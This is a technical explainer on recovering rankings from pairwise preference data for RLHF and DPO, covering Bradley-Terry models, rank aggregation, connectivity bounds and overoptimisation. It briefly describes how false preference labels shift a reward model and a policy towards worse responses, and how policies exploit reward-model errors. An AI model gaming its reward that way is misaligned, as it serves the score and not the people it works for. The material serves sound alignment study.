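# Ranking recovery from human preference data and the limits of its robustness in language model alignment

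## How pairwise judgements train a language model

Ranking recovery means working out the true order of a set of items from comparisons between them when some comparisons are missing, noisy or deliberately false. Sports leagues face a similar problem when they turn match results into a table. Developers now use rankings as part of aligning language models, which means making them behave as people want. They show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect many thousands of answers into a preference dataset. Training turns this dataset into a way of scoring responses, then shifts the model towards responses that score well. Wrong answers in the dataset can therefore cause wrong behaviour in the model, and how easily they do so depends on these training steps.

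The best-known version of those steps is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts to receive higher numbers. In RLHF the number comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The people who supply the judgements are called annotators. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT.

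### Why people compare instead of grading

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing agents behaviours for which nobody had a formula, such as a backflip. People can recognise a backflip even if they can't do one or define one in terms of joint angles. But reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on human judgements of less than 1% of what the system did, and used the model to grade the rest.

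Those judgements were comparisons between two video clips, each one to two seconds long. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning. There is reason to expect the same for text, because people differ in how strictly they grade. One person may give an essay six out of ten where another gives it eight. Asking which of two essays is better removes that difference. But the label does not record how much better the chosen response was, or whether it was good. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on preference data that every response shown may be incorrect, and the chosen one is only the better of them.

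*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to language models, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general-purpose use. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next word of web text, not to do what a user asks. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the resulting models, InstructGPT, as the new default for its customers. According to the announcement, the models follow the preferences of the company's annotators and of the researchers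 who wrote the annotators' instructions.

### From a label to a score

Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old. The policy generates text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another at random, so running it twice gives two different responses, A and B. An annotator reads both and picks A, which gives one comparison with a label recording that A won.

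The usual way to turn such labels into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a latent quality, its score $r$, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))} = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}, \qquad w = \exp(r).$$

Here $w$ is the response's weight. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. If response A has a score of 1.2 and response B has a score of 0.2, their weights are 3.32 and 1.22, and A wins with probability 0.731. The model expects B to win about 27% of the time, so it doesn't treat those wins as errors.

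Nobody observes the true scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

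Here $r_{\text{win}}$ and $r_{\text{lose}}$ are the reward model's current scores for the response labelled the winner and for the other response. With the scores above, a label for A gives a loss of $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. Flipping that label raises the loss to $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. The increase is exactly 1, the gap between the scores, and it equals the gap $d$ for any pair because $\log(1+e^{d}) - \log(1+e^{-d}) = d$. Flipping the label on a near-tie therefore barely changes the loss, while flipping it on a pair whose scores lie 4 apart raises the loss from 0.018 to 4.018.

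A label's effect on training depends on the slope of the loss. In the example, a label for A widens the gap with a slope of size 0.269, and a label for B narrows it with a slope of size 0.731. When the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with this gap, the two effects cancel on average, because 73.1% of labels favour A and 26.9% favour B. Extra flipped labels upset this balance, and each one has a larger effect than the correct label it replaces. The difference grows with the gap, so the labels with the most influence are those that contradict what the reward model has already learned with confidence.

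What must be true of annotators for this to be the right loss? Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out one set of sufficient conditions:

- Each response to a prompt has a fixed true value.
- Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response then looks better.
- The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one for every pair.

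On this reading, the randomness in a label comes from which annotator happened to receive the pair. (Using a normal distribution instead of the logistic gives Thurstone's model, another classical one.) InstructGPT's annotators disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. The last condition is a problem because it makes mistakes extremely rare once the gap is wide, whereas a tired person can click the wrong button on an easy pair as well as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues recognised this in 2017 and built in a 10% chance that the human answers at random. No label can then have a probability below 5%, which caps its loss at about 3.0 however wide the gap. There is no such cap in the reward-model losses published by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues.

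The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their annotators average 0. A more serious difficulty is that annotators compare most responses only once. Sun and colleagues put the typical number of comparisons at N/2 for N responses, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each. The reward model works only because it predicts scores from the text.

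### From a score to a changed model

Once the reward model exists, the annotators can go home. The policy answers a fresh prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically one named proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The quantity it maximises is

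$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its starting point, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the start. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy now produces, of the logarithm of how much more probable they have become, and $\beta$ sets the price per unit.

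The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without the penalty, the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers are unreliable.

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to produce A and B, the score gap of 1 makes A $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as B when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. A mild preference in the scores can thus become a near-certainty in the policy. The penalty limits only how far the policy moves from the starting model,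 so if bad labels have swapped the reward model's scores for A and B, the policy favours B by the same factor.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this solution can be run backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

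The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. It is the same for A and B, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{win}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{win}}|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{lose}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{lose}}|x)}\right).$$

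This is the same logistic loss as before, with the policy used in place of the reward model. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples. For each pair, it raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit scores are 0 and every label, right or wrong, has a loss of 0.693 and equal weight in the update. Once the policy has raised the ratio of A's probability to B's by a factor of 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit gap is 1 and the losses are, as before, 0.313 for a correct label and 1.313 for a flipped one.

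RLHF and DPO both assume that each label is an independent draw from a Bradley-Terry model with one underlying set of scores, and neither standard loss has a term for a label that is simply false. In RLHF, a false label first distorts the reward model, which developers can inspect or retrain before using it to train the policy, while in DPO it affects the policy directly. RLHF also relies on the reward model being accurate for responses that no annotator has seen, whereas DPO relies on the compared responses having come from something close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Where they did not, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model to imitate the winning responses. Under that procedure, a flipped label does harm in both stages, because the reference model learns to imitate the worse response and DPO then trains the policy to favour it.

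### How developers collect comparisons

The simplest design is one pair per judgement. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries this way, sending pairs to their annotators in large batches and retraining on everything gathered so far. But reading the prompt takes time, and collecting only one bit of information per reading seems wasteful. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators therefore chose the best of four responses.

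Ouyang and colleagues had each annotator rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this. The dependence also means that one ranking mistake can affect several labels. An annotator who ranks the best of nine responses last gets eight comparisons wrong, all consistent with one another, whereas a mistake in the one-pair design affects only one label.

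Many interfaces ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. Developers still reduced answers on the eight-point scale to binary labels before training the reward model. For some datasets, an annotator scores each response separately, and the developer pairs the top-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Other datasets need no judgement of quality. For a mathematics problem, a correct answer can serve as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser.

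The timing of collection also matters, because preference data becomes less useful as the model changes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, which works from a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, which gathers new comparisons as the policy changes. Developers generally want pairs from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because different models write differently and a reward model needs to work well on the kind of text it will score. In Lambert's example of a fairly small contract, a data vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks, which costs around half a million dollars, and the developer discards a good part of the early batches.

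### What comparisons do in training now

In 2022, pairwise comparisons were central to post-training, the work that developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace how post-training has changed since then in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds in which it used a reward model only to filter sampled responses and then applied DPO. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the same year, followed DPO with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and no preference data is used. With DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, that kind of training became the main part of post-training. Several 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train more than ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one model.

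Comparisons now have a narrower role in training. In the November 2026 text of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, used mainly for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. The number of comparisons can still be large. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, compared with roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1's last training stage uses reward models trained on preferences to refine a model that has already learned to reason.

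The boundary lies roughly where answers can no longer be checked automatically. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that verifiable rewards are used mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. It adds that even there, correctness does not determine how much to reward style or length. For open-ended tasks, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one and combines into a reward. The quality of that reward is limited by the quality of the model. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to provide five museum artefacts. The rubric includes a requirement for exactly five, which is easy to check, and one for engaging language, which is much harder to check.

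Language models also supply many of the comparisons. The early large-scale case was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle, and RLHF then proceeds as usual. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased, for instance towards responses that the judging model wrote itself. When a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to many labels, the human errors partly cancel but the AI errors do not. Some developers therefore send the hard pairs to people and the rest to a model, and companies still treat good human data as a competitive advantage. How labelling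 for the latest models is divided between people and AI is not public.

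## Recovering a ranking and extending it to new responses

RLHF and DPO both rely on comparisons containing enough information to recover the scores behind them. The simplest test is a fixed list of $n$ responses to one prompt, with a true order from best to worst and honest comparisons between some of the pairs. A ranking method turns these comparisons into an order. Its error is the share of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs it orders wrongly, so a perfect order has an error of 0 and a random one has an error of about 0.5. Four responses make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the true order gives an error of 1/6, or about 17%.

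### Four methods on one matrix

Take four responses with weights 6, 3, 2 and 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference matrix, where each entry is the probability that the response in the row beats the one in the column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.333 | – | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.400 | – | 0.667 |
| D | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.333 | – |

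Suppose annotators have labelled every pair often enough that the observed win rates match these numbers. The Borda count divides each response's wins by its comparisons, which gives scores of 0.758, 0.561, 0.439 and 0.242. Copeland's rule gives a response one point for each opponent it beats more than half the time, so the totals are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Maximum likelihood finds the weights that make the labels most probable. It uses the same logistic loss as a reward model, but fits a separate score for each response instead of training a network.

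The fourth method, *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012), scores responses using a random walk between them. At each step, the walker picks at most one of the responses that annotators compared with the current one, each with probability $1/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of opponents that any response has. The walker moves to the chosen response with a probability equal to the rate at which it beat the current one, and otherwise stays put. From B, the walker moves to A with probability 0.222, to C with 0.133 and to D with 0.083, and stays at B with 0.561. A response's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends on it.

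This recovers the true weights because of a symmetry. If the time spent on each response is proportional to its weight, the traffic from $i$ to $j$ equals the traffic from $j$ to $i$:

$$w_i\cdot\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j} \;=\; w_j\cdot\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

Nothing then moves the shares away from those values, and they settle at 50%, 25%, 16.7% and 8.3%. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) adds that the comparison graph must be connected for this to be the only possible outcome. Beating a strong response counts for more than beating a weak one, because the walker is on the strong response more often and so has more chances to move from it to the winner.

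All four methods return the order A, B, C, D here. They come apart after small changes to the data:

| Data | Borda | Copeland | Maximum likelihood | Rank Centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| All six pairs, but C beats B 55% of the time | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Only A–B, B–C and C–D | A, C, B, D | A, B and C tie, then D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

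In the second row, Copeland's rule moves C above B because it gives a 55% majority the same point as a 95% majority. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) treats this as the rule's main drawback and proposes a minimum margin, with half a point each for anything closer. With a margin of 0.1, B and C would tie. Maximum likelihood must give the same ranking as Borda when every pair has the same number of labels. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero, so each response's expected number of wins equals its observed number, and the response with more wins gets the higher score. Maximum likelihood gives weights of 50.3%, 21.4%, 19.9% and 8.5%, and Rank Centrality gives 50.2%, 21.7%, 19.6% and 8.4%. The weights differ slightly because no Bradley-Terry model fits the altered matrix exactly.

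The third row matters more for real data, where most pairs are missing. B now has a win rate of 0.467, because it faced the strong A, and C has 0.533, because it faced the weak D. Borda therefore ranks C above B, and more labels on the same three pairs would not correct it. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found the same thing: Borda's error stayed above zero however many labels each pair received, while the errors of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood kept falling. (Terms vary here. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses "Copeland" for a method that counts individual comparisons won, which is the Borda count in the sense used here.)

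Borda's mistake in the third row is an error of 17%, the same as for swapping A and B. Yet B and C are close in quality and A and B are not. Negahban and colleagues prefer a measure that weights each misplaced pair by its squared difference in weight:

$$D_w = \Big(\frac{1}{2n\lVert w\rVert^2}\sum_{\text{misplaced pairs}} (w_i-w_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

On this measure, swapping B and C costs 0.05 and swapping A and B costs 0.15.

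Real data also have few labels per pair. A response that has won its only comparison has no finite maximum-likelihood score, and a Rank Centrality random walk that reaches it can never leave. Negahban and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem in the 2002 NASCAR results. P. J. Jones, who drove in one race and came fourth, ranked first of 83 drivers. When the researchers added a few imaginary wins for each driver in every compared pair, Jones dropped to eleventh, and drivers with 36 races ranked highest.

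### How many comparisons, and between which pairs

If the comparison graph splits into two groups with no comparisons between them, adding 5 to every score in one group changes no predicted probability for pairs within either group. The gap between the groups is therefore not identifiable, even with unlimited labels on those pairs. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) assumes a connected graph throughout for this reason.

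A connected graph is enough only because the Bradley-Terry model fills in the missing pairs. In the example with three compared pairs, nobody compared A with C, so the model multiplies the odds of 2 to 1 for A over B by 3 to 2 for B over C to get 3 to 1 for A over C. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that some connected graphs never give a reliable answer under a looser model, which assumes only that the better item wins with some fixed probability above one half. An example is any graph with a large group of items that annotators never compared with one another.

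A planner can connect $n$ responses with $n-1$ well-chosen pairs. Pairs picked at random take more, because some responses go unpicked for a long time. The graph becomes connected at around $\tfrac{1}{2}n\log n$ random pairs, which for 1,000 responses is about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible ones. No method can rank reliably with fewer, and Negahban and colleagues prove that Rank Centrality needs only slightly more. In their setting, chance selects each pair with probability $d/n$, so that a response meets about $d$ others, and annotators label each selected pair $k$ times. Their guarantee has two conditions. The first is that $d$ is no smaller than $10C^2\log n$. The second is that each response receives enough labels in total, with $kd$ no smaller than $128C^2b^5\log n$. When both hold, the chance that the estimate breaks the following limit is at most $10n^{-C/8}$:

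$$\frac{\lVert \pi - w\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} \;\le\; 8C\,b^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{kd}},$$

where $\pi$ holds the estimated weights, $w$ the true ones (both scaled to sum to 1), $b$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, and $C$ is a constant. The total number of labels is about $nkd/2$, so the error goes to zero once that total grows faster than $n\log n$. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. Negahban and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

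The constants are too large to use for planning a dataset. At $C=8$, the smallest value covered by the companion theorem for general graphs, the first condition requires comparing each response with $640\log n$ others, which is impossible with fewer than about 5,500 responses. The factor $b^5$ can be larger still. If scores span 3 units, $b$ is about 20 and $b^5$ is over three million. The theorem describes how the error grows or shrinks, but simulations suggest that the actual error is far smaller than the bound. With 400 items, about 60 opponents each, 32 labels per pair and $b=10$, the errors of Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood were almost indistinguishable from each other and from the Cramér-Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit on the error of unbiased estimates.

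When the pairs are not chosen at random, the number of comparisons needed also depends on the shape of the graph. A simpler walker moves to a random neighbour at every step and ignores who won. The spectral gap $\xi$, a number between 0 and 1, measures how quickly this walker's position stops depending on the starting point. The gap is small when the graph has a bottleneck. For a general connected graph, the number of comparisons that Negahban and colleagues require grows as $1/\xi^2$, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

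Shah and colleagues obtain a related result for maximum likelihood. Their measure of connection is $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of comparisons that each pair receives. With $m$ comparisons in total, the expected squared error of the scores, added up over all $n$ responses, is at most

$$c\,\frac{n}{\lambda_2\, m},$$

where $c$ depends on the range of the scores. The best possible graphs bring this down to the order of $n^2/m$. Comparing every pair achieves it, and so does comparing every response with a single reference response (a star). Another good choice is an expander, a sparse graph in which every group of responses has many links to the rest. On a path, where each response meets only its neighbours in a line, the error in the worst case lies between the orders of $n^3/m$ and $n^4/m$, because the gap between the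 two ends is a sum of $n-1$ separate estimates. To keep the average error per response steady as the list grows, comparisons must increase in proportion to $n$ on a good graph and at least to $n^2$ on a path.

A barbell, which is two fully compared groups joined by a single pair, does as badly as the path. Two groups of ten give 91 compared pairs. If annotators spread 9,100 labels evenly over those pairs, only the 100 on the joining pair determine how the two groups stand relative to each other.

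A random walk on a star graph alternates between the centre and the rim, so its position always depends on where it started. The spectral gap $\xi$ is therefore 0, and the Rank Centrality bound gives no guarantee, although maximum likelihood does as well on the star as on any graph. A large spectral gap is thus sufficient for a good design but not necessary.

### Scoring responses that nobody compared

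Some rankings of language models fit this theory well. Chatbot Arena, a public site, ranks whole models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. The total is far more than $n\log n$, which is about 630 for 130 models.

In a preference dataset for training, by contrast, annotators never compare responses to different prompts. When they compare each response only once, the graph is a collection of separate edges. Ranking recovery then only repeats the labels, and it gives no scores for text the policy has not yet written.

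Reward models avoid this problem by predicting the score from the text. Suppose a language model turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$. Comparisons about tides and tax law then both provide information about the same $d$ parameters in $\theta$. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of responses, and the estimate extends to any text with an embedding. The graph of responses need not be connected, but the compared pairs must be varied enough to determine every part of $\theta$ that matters.

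Real reward models use a neural network instead of the weighted sum. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's predicted preferences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true score is a smooth function of the embedding. The rate they guarantee slows as $d$ rises, and for embeddings with thousands of numbers it is too slow to explain why reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons work.

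They also argue that a reward model only has to get the order of responses right, because any increasing transformation of the true score gives the same best response out of several. This is enough when developers sample many responses and keep the top one, but not for the RLHF objective, whose solution depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

All of this takes for granted that a true set of scores generated the labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the data instead. They treat a preference dataset as draws from a distribution $P(x,y^+,y^-)$ over a prompt, a winner and a loser, and define the conditional preference distribution, for two responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, as

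$$\omega(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,a,b)+P(x,b,a)}.$$

This is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins. It is defined for any labeling process, but only for pairs that can occur in the dataset.

A Bradley-Terry model can represent these shares exactly when there is a positive function $h$ with

$$\frac{P(x,a,b)}{P(x,b,a)}=\frac{h(x,a)}{h(x,b)},$$

and the score is then $\log h$. In practical terms, the odds must multiply to 1 around every loop of comparisons. In the original matrix above, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 2, 1.5 and 1/3, and their product is 1. After the change that lets C beat B 55% of the time, the product is 0.55, so no set of scores reproduces the matrix.

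Pukdee and colleagues identify one way of building a dataset that guarantees the condition. For each prompt, draw the winner from one distribution $p_+$ and the loser independently from another, $p_-$. The ratio above then factors, and the score is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A developer who pairs the output of a strong model with that of a weak one gets this structure. The score then measures how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one, which is the same as quality only if quality is what separates the two models. Pukdee and colleagues warn against the opposite design, editing a poor response to produce the good one. If the edited version always wins, $\omega$ is 1 for that pair, and no finite scores give a probability of 1.

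Independence is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry model to fit, but not necessary. When a policy samples two responses and an annotator follows the model exactly, the winner and the loser are not independent draws, yet the model fits perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some independent distribution would give the same preferences. They also acknowledge that independence is hard to test with high-dimensional text. The loop test is no easier to apply, because a dataset with one comparison per response contains no loops.

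What does training recover when the condition fails? The proof takes a few lines. Consider one pair, let $\omega$ be the true share of wins for the first response, and let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives it. Collecting the labels for both outcomes, the average loss on this pair is

$$-\omega\log p-(1-\omega)\log(1-p)\;=\;H(\omega)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence from the true share to the model's probability, which is zero only when they are equal. Averaging over pairs, weighted by how often each occurs, shows that minimising the logistic loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence. If the true preferences have Bradley-Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough, the closest model matches them exactly.

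In the altered matrix, the closest model gives B a 51.8% chance of beating C, although annotators prefer C 55% of the time. Correcting that pair would worsen the fit on the other five pairs by more than it improved the fit on this one. If annotators labelled B–C twice as often as every other pair, with the same preferences, the closest model would rank C above B. When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the order that training recovers therefore depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

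Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result on synthetic data. They started with preferences that follow a known Bradley-Terry model, then altered them around loops of three without changing the closest Bradley-Terry model. Fits to both versions approached the same scores as the data grew. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win probability was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data of the same kind would not remove the extra error, which comes from the model's form.

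### Margin and connectivity

With finite data, a reward model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues call the true gap the margin. They trace the error to a second quantity, connectivity, which extends the idea of a well-connected graph to scores predicted from text. Take any two reward models $f$ and $g$ that training could produce, and let $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ be the gaps they assign to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

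$$\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{average variance of }f-g\text{ over test responses to the same prompt}}.$$

Connectivity is 0 if two reward models give the same predictions on every training pair but different ones on the test responses, because more training data of that kind cannot show which model is right. For a fixed list of $n$ responses with a free score each, connectivity equals $n\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the same quantity that Shah and colleagues use. With 100 responses, connectivity is about 2 when annotators compare every pair equally often and about 0.001 when they compare only neighboring responses along a path.

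The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order. For any threshold $k>0$, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{margin}\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term falls as the dataset grows and rises with the flexibility of the reward model. A wide margin makes the first term large. Good connectivity makes the second small.

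In synthetic experiments with 16 items, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity depended heavily on how the losing responses were chosen. It was about 4 when they were close to a random selection, 0.03 when they were nearly always the worst available and 0.006 when they were nearly always the best. Both extremes concentrate comparisons on a few responses. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when margins were already wide, and did not help when true gaps were tiny.

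Pukdee and colleagues then used real preference data. For each of four public datasets, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training dataset | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
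|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety. Their margins are wider than SHP's, but their connectivity to the test pairs is much lower, and so is their accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity of the four datasets but lower accuracy than UltraFeedback, whose margins are wider. Neither margin nor connectivity alone ranks the datasets correctly by accuracy, which fits the theory.

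Four datasets are little evidence for a rule with two factors, though, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test set came from the same source. The margins come from the trained reward models, while the theorem concerns the unknown true scores. The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so accuracy means agreement with that model, not with people. The connectivity figures are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Connectivity in this version of the test is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, with the number of pairs held fixed, the choice of dataset changed accuracy by 8 percentage points.

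### Why thin data call for pessimism

Average accuracy on a test set is not quite what RLHF needs. The policy searches for responses with high scores, so the errors that matter most are at the top of the reward model's ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the consequences for linear scores, $r=\theta\cdot\phi$, with a fixed embedding and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. From $m$ comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

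$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 m}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ limits the size of $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the formula usable when some directions have no data. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the embedding differences between compared responses. The left side weights errors by $\Sigma$, so an error counts more in directions where compared responses differed more often. The bound can therefore be small even when the estimate is badly wrong about a feature that few comparisons tested. If the entry of $\Sigma$ for one feature is 100 times smaller than for another, the bound allows an error 10 times larger in the first feature's coefficient.

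The factor $\gamma = 1/(2+e^{-LB}+e^{LB})$, where $L$ limits the size of an embedding, shrinks quickly as the range of scores grows. Raising $LB$ from 2 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 250. This happens because nearly every comparison between two very unequal responses favors the same one, so each label carries little information about the size of the gap.

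Zhu and colleagues also check InstructGPT's practice of splitting each ranking into pairs. The resulting estimate still converges on the right answer, but fitting the whole ranking at once is more accurate with large samples. In simulations, this advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

A good estimate of $\theta$ in this sense does not ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, at every sample size above one. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeated 100 times at each size, the error in $\theta$ fell as the theory predicts, but the policy did not improve. As with the NASCAR driver who ranked first after a single race, a response with little data has an uncertain score, and picking the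 maximum favours scores that are too high by chance. Zhu and colleagues connect this to overoptimisation, where the true quality of a policy's answers rises and then falls as training raises the reward model's score.

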